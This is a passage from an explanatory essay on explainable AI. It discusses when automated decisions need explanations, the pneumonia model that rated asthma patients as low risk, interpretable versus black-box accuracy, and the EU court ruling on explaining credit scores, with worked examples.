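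Many uses of AI pass this test without explanations. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognized 93 percent of cases, against 73 percent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it can't do harm, because if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without the software. He admits in a footnote that this might not hold if operators came to assume there was no cardiac arrest whenever the software gave no alert.

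Robbins would not let machine learning make harmful decisions at all. An explanation is useful only if a person can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, he argues, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

The last step fails because people can often recognize a good reason without being able to write down a complete set of rules. In Buijsman's example, most of us can tell whether someone drives well and for sensible reasons, but nobody has managed to reduce driving to a list of instructions. It is also easier to spot a bad reason than to list all the good ones. For example, a judge can reject a risk score based on race without knowing how to predict reoffending.

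Robbins's more basic point, that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, still holds despite this objection and fits what the juries wanted. The same jurors, given the same three types of system, wanted different things for different decisions. But they differed from Robbins on which decisions need an explanation. He judges by possible harm, while most of them were content with an unexplained stroke diagnosis, even though a wrong one could kill the patient.

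Robbins also holds that the explanation should go to the person who uses the system, since that person has to accept or overrule its output. A loan officer can judge whether the bank set the right limit on debt relative to income, but an applicant who learns that her debts were over the limit usually can't. Robbins allows that the applicant may be owed an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake.

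Vredenburgh (2022) focuses on those other purposes. According to Buijsman, she argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy. They need to know enough about the rules to plan their lives around them, and enough about a decision to challenge a mistake or unfair treatment. This matters even if the explanation doesn't change how many decisions are right, because people should be able to influence what happens to them. Bob, for example, can spot a missed payment that isn't his, even though he can't assess the bank's lending policy.

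Her argument offers a principled reason for what the jurors said about job applicants and offenders, who could use an explanation to change something. It is weaker for a stroke patient, who needs treatment within hours and has nobody to persuade. It also assumes the explanation contains something the person can use, which a list of features may not.

The argument doesn't establish how much accuracy should be given up for a right to self-advocacy, and that choice also affects other people. If a less accurate system sends the wrong offender to a rehabilitation program, the person harmed may be the next victim, not the offender who benefits from the explanation.

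One compromise is to publish a system's purpose, performance and known biases without explaining individual outputs. In the 2026 paper, Buijsman notes that people could then object to the system as a whole. But a person who thinks a generally good system got her case wrong would still have little to base an objection on.

### Accurate systems under human oversight

In his main reply to the reliability view, Buijsman accepts that outcomes are what count. He argues that an accurate system does not guarantee good outcomes, because in high-stakes settings a person usually decides what to do with its output. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

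A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose a system diagnoses 95 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 85 correctly. They agree on 84 patients and are both correct on 82 of them. They disagree on the other 16, and the system is correct on 13 of these and the doctor on 3.

| How the doctor handles the 16 disagreements | Correct final diagnoses, of 100 |
|---|---|
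| Always keeps her own view | 82 + 3 = 85 |
| Settles 12 correctly | 82 + 12 = 94 |
| Always follows the system | 82 + 13 = 95 |
| Settles all 16 correctly | 82 + 16 = 98 |

If she distrusts the system because it gives no reasons, and she keeps her own view, the hospital gains nothing from the system's accuracy. Buijsman cites experiments in which people did roughly this, and others in which they followed bad advice because they had stopped paying attention. A good explanation might help her see which of the 16 cases she has got wrong.

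But the explanation would have to let her settle more than 13 of the 16 correctly. Otherwise, the hospital would do better if she always obeyed the system, as pilots do with a resolution advisory. The argument therefore depends on having an overseer. The juries voted on automated decisions, so someone who shares London's view could answer that the hospital should let the better system decide.

Buijsman's second argument applies even then. Organizations improve their decisions partly because people challenge those decisions and someone finds out what went wrong. A patient who knows what data the system used can correct false data, but to challenge the system's reasoning she has to know what it was. Developers can sometimes work out the cause of an error from its pattern, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but many errors have less obvious causes.

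Buijsman admits that current explanation methods often don't help, which weakens both arguments. Most experiments found little or no improvement when people saw feature attributions or counterfactuals. He thinks this is because the methods fail to make the systems understandable, and he points to a few studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce overreliance. That is a reasonable reading, but it means his case rests partly on a prediction that better explanations would help. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, there is no objection to it based on outcomes.

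He proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision and giving opaque systems jobs in which they don't make that decision. One system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about a patient. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it without mentioning the software. At a health insurer, a system approves straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help, so every customer whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

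The insurer's arrangement would suit the criminal justice case fairly well. A system could offer rehabilitation to people with a low risk of reoffending and leave every decision to charge someone to an officer. The arrangement would not work for allocating kidneys or hiring. Paying one claim takes nothing from the next customer, so nobody needs an explanation of an approval. But when a hospital gives a kidney to one patient, it refuses that kidney to all the others, who can only ask about the matching system's output. The hospital may therefore have to choose between an opaque system and an interpretable one. A model for pneumonia patients suggests that the interpretable one need not be much less accurate.

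## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States tested several kinds of machine learning on the records of pneumonia patients, about one in ten of whom had died. The researchers wanted to predict each patient's risk on arrival, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send the rest home with antibiotics. One program produced rules that a person could read, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

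Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the patient records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models had data on the patients' condition but not their treatment, so asthma itself appeared to lower the risk of death.

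The project's most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could interpret. The researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to fix that, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They worried more about what else it might have learned. If hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, the network might also treat pregnancy as lowering risk, and nobody would notice. They decided to use only models that people could understand, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its weight for asthma was also wrong, but they could change it by hand.

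### Why the test records agreed with the model

Developers normally test a model on records they held back from training. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues did this in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), using one of the project's two datasets, which covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They trained eight models on a random 70 percent of the patients and tested them on the other 30 percent. The asthma patients in the test set had therefore received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model that predicted few deaths among them would be right.

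Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die at home. A hospital needs to know the 20 percent figure before it sends them home. But a model that predicts 5 percent would match the test records better, because the patients in those records received intensive care. A developer who chose between the models by test score would therefore choose the one that dangerously understates the risk of sending patients home.

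The test measures the risk of death for a patient in a given condition who gets the usual treatment. The hospital needs the risk for the same patient at home. Cooper and colleagues had records only for hospital patients, so they explicitly assumed that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That may be true of most mild cases, but the low risk of asthma patients depended on being in hospital. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would withdraw the care that kept their risk low.

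More records of the same kind would not help, since they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong risk. In a talk on the case, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients that did extremely well on its test set. He said it would not be safe to use on real patients unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

### A model that experts can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the values. Their version also has terms for some pairs of inputs and is known as a GA2M:

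log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline that reflects the average patient. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one input, such as age. Each *f*ᵢⱼ is the surface for a pair of inputs, and a person can view this surface as a heat map. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces.

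The training method first builds the curves out of many small decision trees, then finds pairs of inputs that account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, which could form 1,035 pairs, but it uses only 10. One of these pairs is age and cancer. Two separate curves could not represent their combined effect, because risk rises with age among patients without cancer but is highest for the youngest among those with cancer.

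An expert reads a term by looking at its curve. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. So being under 50 lowers the predicted risk and being over 70 raises it, whatever the patient's other results.

The table shows the sum for a 40-year-old with asthma who is breathing normally. The baseline and the age value come from Caruana and colleagues, and the other values are invented. The terms not shown add up to zero.

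| Term | Original model | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 40 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Breathing rate | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Age with breathing rate | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total | −3.20 | −2.80 | −2.40 |
| Probability of death, 1 / (1 + e^−total) | 3.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% |

If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 5 percent, it would send this patient home under the original model and keep her in hospital under either edited version. The edit is quick and doesn't change the other terms. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can remove one without raising or lowering the predictions overall.

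The expert still has to choose the new value, and can't estimate it from the records because they include no asthma patients who stayed at home. The edit may also fix only part of the fault. The model's inputs include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and their terms may also reflect some of the benefit of intensive care.

The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. An odd curve for heart rate led them to discover that the database contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, because it stored normal values as zero. It stored missing values as zero too, so nobody could tell normal heart rates from missing ones.

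### How accurate the readable model was

Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They also tried to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of going home, using nearly 4,000 inputs and data on about 296,700 patients.

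| | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

LogitBoost, like a random forest, combines many small models into one that people can't follow. The GA2M did slightly better than both on pneumonia and tied with LogitBoost on readmission. Caruana and colleagues left the neural network out of the comparison, but they mention that it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

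Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from using exact measurements. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors drew up, such as ages 69 to 72, and the GA2M lost about 0.01 when it used the same ranges.

The readmission model is harder to call interpretable because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues looked at only the six largest terms for each of three patients. That explains a single prediction well, but someone looking for another rule like the asthma one would have to read the curves one by one.

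### Whether interpretable models have to be less accurate

Many researchers assume that the most accurate models will be the hardest to understand. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the US defense research agency, that calls the tension between accuracy and interpretability "inherent". London's argument for judging medical AI by its results depends on this assumption, because if an interpretable model were equally accurate, a hospital could choose it without getting worse results.

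Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks hospitals and courts can usually have an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of adding explanations to black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for people to follow. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson point out that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements. They doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and they complain that most developers never try to build an interpretable model.

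One argument against black boxes holds regardless of accuracy. As Hatherley and colleagues note, a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model. If it matched the model everywhere and people could understand it, the developer could use it in place of the model. An approximation could be good for most pneumonia patients but poor for the few with asthma, so a developer might not notice that the model wrongly rates those patients as low risk.

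The pneumonia project provides some evidence for the claim about accuracy. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained models on 1,601 patients from the project's second dataset and tested them on 686. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.863. Of the more readable models, the rule-learning program reached 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network, and logistic regression reached only 0.774. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients and then got worse with more, possibly because of how the researchers selected its inputs. The gap between it and the network therefore seems to reflect one poor model more than a general loss of accuracy from interpretability.

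Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains in accuracy are worth having. They estimated that following the network could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year by reducing admissions. They call the estimate preliminary and list its assumption that patients whom the hospitals had admitted would have done equally well at home. The network would have sent home 394 of the test patients, and the published figures imply that 132 of them had been in hospital. Nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home, and the example of the asthma patients is a reason not to assume they would have done as well.

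Newer results for tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each input, still show small differences between interpretable models and black boxes on many datasets. *XNNTab*, an interpretable neural network from late 2025, matched the black boxes on some datasets and fell slightly behind the best of them on another, though its developers ran the comparison themselves. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. That gap matters, although the additive model used smooth curves called splines, which Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than curves built from trees. The 2026 paper concludes, contrary to Rudin, that a developer can keep the black box, add explanations, and lose little of what the additive model would have shown.

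How much accuracy an additive model loses depends heavily on how the inputs interact. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared additive models on six datasets. For predicting bicycle rentals, an additive model without terms for pairs of inputs had a typical error of 99.8, and adding pairs cut it to 49.4. For predicting diabetes, pairs raised the AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831, and simple logistic regression scored 0.825. Even pairs are not enough when patterns involve many inputs at once, which *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes as the main weakness of additive models.

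Koike also questions whether GA2Ms are as readable as their supporters claim. Their surfaces often have so many bumps and irregular edges that an expert can't check them against existing knowledge. His alternative restricts the surface for each pair of features to a single smooth hill or valley. On bicycle rentals, its error of 66.0 was better than that of the additive models without pairs but worse than the GA2M's. So even among interpretable models, there is some trade-off between accuracy and whether an expert can actually check the model, rather than only read it in principle.

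For images and text, the trade-off is much harder to avoid. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, though Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes. People can read a curve for age because age means something by itself. The useful patterns in images and text combine many inputs, because a pixel means almost nothing without its neighbors and a word's meaning can depend on the sentence around it. Today's leading language models are all large neural networks, and nobody has built an interpretable model that can do the same work.

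Rudin's advice therefore suits the pneumonia case well, since the data was tabular and an interpretable model lost little or no accuracy. Trying such a model first is sensible for similar decisions, but the results don't show that one will always be good enough.

### What an expert can miss

The asthma rule was easy to catch because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. A reader without medical training might have accepted it as a discovery. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another additive model with readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or measurement practices and that subject experts need to validate them.

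Experts would probably miss a fault that agreed with their expectations. Suppose doctors treated the oldest patients less aggressively, so that more of them died. The model's age curve would rise more steeply than the illness alone justified, but experts already expect risk to rise with age. Caruana and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for a small jump in risk at age 86. They could question the jump only because the model showed the curve in fine detail, and they would have had no reason to question a smooth rise.

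An expert can also explain almost any pattern. The same model shows a drop in risk above age 100. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably an accident of having few patients that old, but add that people who reach 100 may be unusually hardy. Both explanations are reasonable, and the curve doesn't show which is right. An expert who trusts the wrong explanation might delete a true pattern or keep a false one. London sees this danger in relying on medical theories.

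The case also doesn't prove that the hospital's own model had to be interpretable. In the 1990s, the researchers found the fault by reading one model and then inferred that the neural network had it too. They could have checked the network by changing the asthma entry in many patients' files and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. With 46 inputs, they could have run that check on every input and shown the results to a doctor. Faults that depended on several inputs together would have been harder to find, and a model with only 10 pairs has a clear advantage there.

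### Whether a trial would have found it

A prospective trial follows patients after doctors start using the model, so it can measure what happens when predictions change the treatment. Cooper and colleagues proposed one in 1997. They considered it unethical to assign patients at random to home or hospital, so they suggested giving the model to some doctors and not others, then comparing the two groups' patient outcomes and how many patients each group treated at home. In a later trial of this general kind, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

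A trial could have exposed the asthma fault even if no one suspected it, but it could also have missed it. Suppose half of 1,743 patients have doctors who use the faulty model, one patient in 20 has asthma, and staying at home raises an asthma patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points. The model would cause about four extra deaths among the 870 or so patients whose doctors use it. If about 87 of those patients would have died anyway, chance alone could easily change that number by nine in either direction. The researchers could compare the asthma patients separately, but they would need a reason to pick that group.

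Doctors in the trial might also ignore the model and admit asthma patients anyway. The model would then look safe, and the fault would harm patients later if doctors came to rely on it. If the trial did reveal the fault, it would be because patients had died. It makes sense to read the model first, remove the faults that experts can recognize, and then run the trial to look for the others.

### What developers need and doctors may not

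The asthma fault was a property of the whole model and reflected how hospitals had treated patients. Developers therefore needed a global explanation to find it, and needed it before anyone used the model. This need is greatest when the training records show the results of earlier decisions and the model will change how such decisions are made. A lender has a similar problem because it has repayment records only for people it lent to.

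An emergency department doctor who sees that asthma lowered her patient's score may catch the fault for that patient, but she has 56 terms to consider and other people waiting. She also sees too few cases to notice that the model is wrong about a whole group. Once the developers have corrected the asthma term and a trial has shown good results, she may not need to know how the curves were built, much as a pilot doesn't need the penalty table behind an advisory.

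She may still want reasons for a particular prediction when it conflicts with her judgment, and experiments with clinicians have tested whether such explanations help. But she shouldn't have to find faults that the developers could have removed beforehand. A patient she sends home would have even less chance of finding them, though he might well notice if his asthma were missing from his file.

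## A refused phone contract and the explanation owed to the applicant

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had arrived at its result. Her dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a firm has to explain to someone in her position.

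CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the authority ordered the firm to provide it. The firm went to court and argued that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

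CK could do very little with that. If the data were her age, sex and address, for example, she would still not know whether her address had raised or lowered her score, or whether the firm had the right address. There were also signs that the information was false. The firm reported a score that indicated very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal of a contract for 10 euros a month.

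An Austrian federal court ruled against the firm in October 2019, and the ruling became final, but the firm told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK challenged that decision, so a Vienna court had to decide what the firm must disclose.

The court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data the firm had used
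- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether EU law required all this.

### How a credit score became a decision

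The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This left a possible gap in credit scoring, because an agency could argue that it only calculates a score and that the phone company or bank makes the decision. The company or bank making the decision usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, so it can't explain the score.

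The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, closed this gap. A lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender had to explain the score but couldn't, and the agency that could explain it had no duty to do so.

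The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Court left the German court to establish whether the score had determined the refusal and whether one of the GDPR's exceptions allowed such a decision. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented.

Whether a score counts as the decision depends on how the receiving company uses it. If a phone company refuses everyone below a fixed number, the score is the decision. If a loan officer weighs the same score against an applicant's bank statements and often departs from it, the score probably isn't the decision. An applicant can't easily find out how the score was used, and a company may exaggerate how much its staff contributed. The same issue arose when Uber's software suspended drivers.

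### What the Court required of the firm

The CJEU paused CK's case until it had decided the SCHUFA case. The Vienna court then did not withdraw its questions, because the SCHUFA judgment did not settle what an explanation has to contain.

Legal scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the regulation explicitly mentions one only in recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction. The CJEU held that the right exists, largely because the GDPR allows people to contest an automated decision and they can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

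The firm therefore has to give CK a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her tell which of her data the firm used. The firm can't avoid this by pointing out that its system is complicated.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal duty. If the firm told CK about a calculation that gave her a good score but sent the phone company a bad score from another calculation, it has to explain how it reached the bad score and why the two differ. She is also entitled to see the credit profile.

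Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty to explain, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even a mathematician might learn little about her own case from a formula. For example, a patient given only the pneumonia model's equation could not work out her risk without the curves and her test results.

But the Vienna court's expert had included the formula so that CK could recalculate her score, using her own values and a list of other scores, and check whether the firm was telling the truth. She can't do that with a few plain sentences. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be worthless if firms could give false information, and it asked whether an applicant must be able to verify what she is told. The CJEU required an explanation of the real procedure but did not require that the applicant be able to verify it herself. She may have to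 rely on a data protection authority or a court, which can demand information that the firm would not give her.

### Who sees a trade secret

A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must now give the information to the authority or court instead of simply refusing. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

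For example, a judge could check the expert's list of other people's scores against the firm's account to see whether the same rule produced them, without showing CK her neighbors' scores. CK would receive the short explanation and the judge the detailed one. EASA makes a similar distinction between what a pilot needs in flight and what an investigator needs afterwards.

The arrangement works only if the authority or court has someone who can examine a scoring system, and it can be slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian federal court and the CJEU's judgment. Few people would pursue a 10-euro phone contract for that long, so most applicants will have to make do with what the company first tells them.

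### Two explanations of the same refusal

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result of the applicant's credit profile. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The obvious alternative is a list of the main factors, and a hypothetical applicant shows how the two differ.

Suppose Eva applies for a phone contract, and the company accepts anyone with a credit score of at least 550. The scoring system starts everyone at 500 points. It adds 20 points for each full year at the current address, up to five years, and 5 points for each 100 euros of monthly income, up to 3,000 euros. It subtracts 60 points for each late payment in the past two years.

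| | Eva | Average accepted customer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Late payments | −120 (two) | 0 (none) | −120 |
| Time at address | 20 (one year) | 80 (four years) | −60 |
| Monthly income | 90 (€1,800) | 110 (€2,200) | −20 |
| Total | 490 | 690 | −200 |

A list of main factors might read:

> Your score was 490 and we require 550. Compared with the average customer we accept, you lost 120 points for two late payments in the past two years, 60 points for living at your address for one year instead of four, and 20 points for an income of €1,800 a month instead of €2,200.

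A counterfactual explanation might read:

> Your score was 490 and we require 550. If you had made one late payment in the past two years instead of two, and your other details had been the same, your score would have been 550 and we would have accepted you.

Both explanations are faithful to the scoring system, but they have different uses. The table lists three errors that Eva's file might contain.

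| Error in the file | Score after correction | With the list of factors | With the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late payment was someone else's | 550, accepted | Eva can spot the error | Eva can spot the error and knows that correcting it is enough |
| Eva has lived at her address for five years, not one | 570, accepted | Eva can spot the error | Eva learns nothing about the address |
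| Eva earns €2,200 a month, not €1,800 | 510, refused | Eva can spot the error and see that it cost her only 20 points | Eva learns nothing about the income |

The list is better for finding errors because it covers everything that counted against her, while the counterfactual is better for showing that a particular correction would change the outcome. But a counterfactual about her two late bills could distract her from the wrong address, and correcting the address would have got her the contract. She might accept that she paid the bills late and not check anything else.

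If both late payments are real, Eva can't undo them, and neither explanation tells her what to do next. The most useful fact for her is that a late payment stops counting after two years. If the older one was 16 months ago, her score will rise to 550 in eight months even if she does nothing. The company could easily add this to either explanation, but someone there would have to think about what Eva can do with the explanation.

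#### How the list can mislead

The numbers in the list depend on whom the company compares Eva with. The average customer it accepts has no late payments. If the average applicant has one, comparing her with that applicant would attribute only 60 points to her late payments, the same as to her address. Both lists would describe the same calculation correctly, but she might draw different conclusions from them about what mattered most.

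Eva may also take the list as advice. If she finds a job that pays 400 euros a month more, she removes one of the three factors but still scores only 510. She could work this out from the points, but without them she can't tell how little her income mattered.

#### How the counterfactual can mislead

The company could have chosen a different, equally true counterfactual. Eva would also have scored exactly 550 with four years at her address, or with an income of 3,000 euros. If the company had chosen the one about income, she might have concluded that she had no chance of a contract for years, although she will qualify in eight months.

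A counterfactual also describes a single change with everything else staying the same, but other things in people's lives change while they act on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who assumes that the bank's advice will still be valid when she is two years older. With a complex model, it may not be. Even with the simple scoring system in Eva's case, if Eva moves to a new apartment before she reapplies, she loses the 20 points for her address, scores 530 and is refused again.

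She would probably also assume that doing better than the explanation requires can't hurt her. That is true of her scoring system, where more income never lowers the score. But a complex model could accept her at an income of 2,300 euros and refuse her at 2,600, because it learned an odd pattern from its data. The company may also replace the model or raise the threshold before she returns, so she can't rely on any counterfactual unless the company agrees to honor it.

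#### What neither explanation covers

The counterfactual alone may not satisfy the CJEU, even though the Court suggested something like it. The Court also required that the applicant understand which of her data the firm used, but from the counterfactual Eva would learn only about her late payments. The two explanations together would still fit in a short letter. Eva can also ask for a copy of her data, because the right of access covers both the data and the logic of the decision.

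Even with all of this, Eva can't judge whether it is fair to give people fewer points because they moved recently. That would take payment records for many customers, and she has only her own file. She also can't tell a faithful explanation from a false one. CK might never have suspected hers if the firm had not reported a good score just after the phone company refused her.

### Other legal duties to explain

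Laws other than the GDPR might also help an applicant like Eva. The laws differ in when they require an explanation, who must give it, and what it must cover.

| | When it applies | Who explains | What they explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The firm responsible for the automated decision, which can be a scoring agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
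| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The lender | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects | The organization that uses the system | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
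| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The lender | The specific main reasons |

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from November 20, 2026. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out, automated processing only has to be "involved" in the credit assessment, so a borrower doesn't have to show that the computer decided alone. The directive therefore covers cases where a loan officer considers a score alongside other factors. The borrower can also ask for a person to intervene and for a review, so they have a way to challenge the decision after getting the explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that courts should look to the GDPR when they interpret the directive, because both laws describe the explanation in similar words. If courts do this, the judgment in CK's case will matter for ordinary loans as well.

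Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision, including hiring and the pricing of life and health insurance. It requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might argue that it met this duty if it told an applicant that her credit score was one of three criteria and was too low, without explaining how the score was produced. The judgment in CK's case rules out such a limited answer under the GDPR. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so people refused credit will probably rely mostly on the GDPR and the directive.

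It is not entirely clear when applicants can start relying on Article 86. The AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as credit and recruitment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it directly, but Chapter III, Section 1 determines which systems count as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system whose role it must explain. Someone refused a job before then would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

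In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must also be the ones the lender used, much as the CJEU requires.

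However, the official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can state "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. A notice like this would list late payments, length of residence and income for Eva, with no figures. She would know where to look for errors, but not which correction would change the result. But she would get the notice without having to prove that a computer made the decision, and CK's experience shows how much trouble that can save an applicant.

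Many countries require less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts EU law with India's data protection act, which entitles people to a summary of their data and how an organization processes it, but not to an explanation of a decision.

### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

According to the CJEU's press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. An experiment by researchers in Dublin, described in UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, raises the possibility that explanations discourage people from challenging decisions.

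The researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), another learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received no explanation. All participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

Participants who received an explanation were more confident that the process was reliable, averaging 4.22 against 2.82 for those who received none. Their emotional trust in it was also higher, at 3.60 against 2.72. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, but 4.46 with the process explanation and 4.33 with the outcome explanation. Participants who received an explanation still leaned toward appealing on the whole, since both averages are above the middle of the scale.

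The press release presents this as good news for courts, since people who trust a process are more likely to regard its results as legitimate. But a drop in appeals is good only if the people who give up had no good grounds to appeal. Suppose a court makes 100 rulings with the help of AI, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| | No explanation | With explanations that only reassure | With explanations that help people judge |
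|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 80 right rulings | 48 (60%) | 32 (40%) | 24 (30%) |
| Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| All appeals | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Appeals fall from 60 to 40 in both cases. The number of wrong rulings that go unchallenged rises from 8 to 12 if the explanations only reassure people, but falls to 4 if they help people judge. A researcher who measured only the average intention to appeal could not tell these two cases apart.

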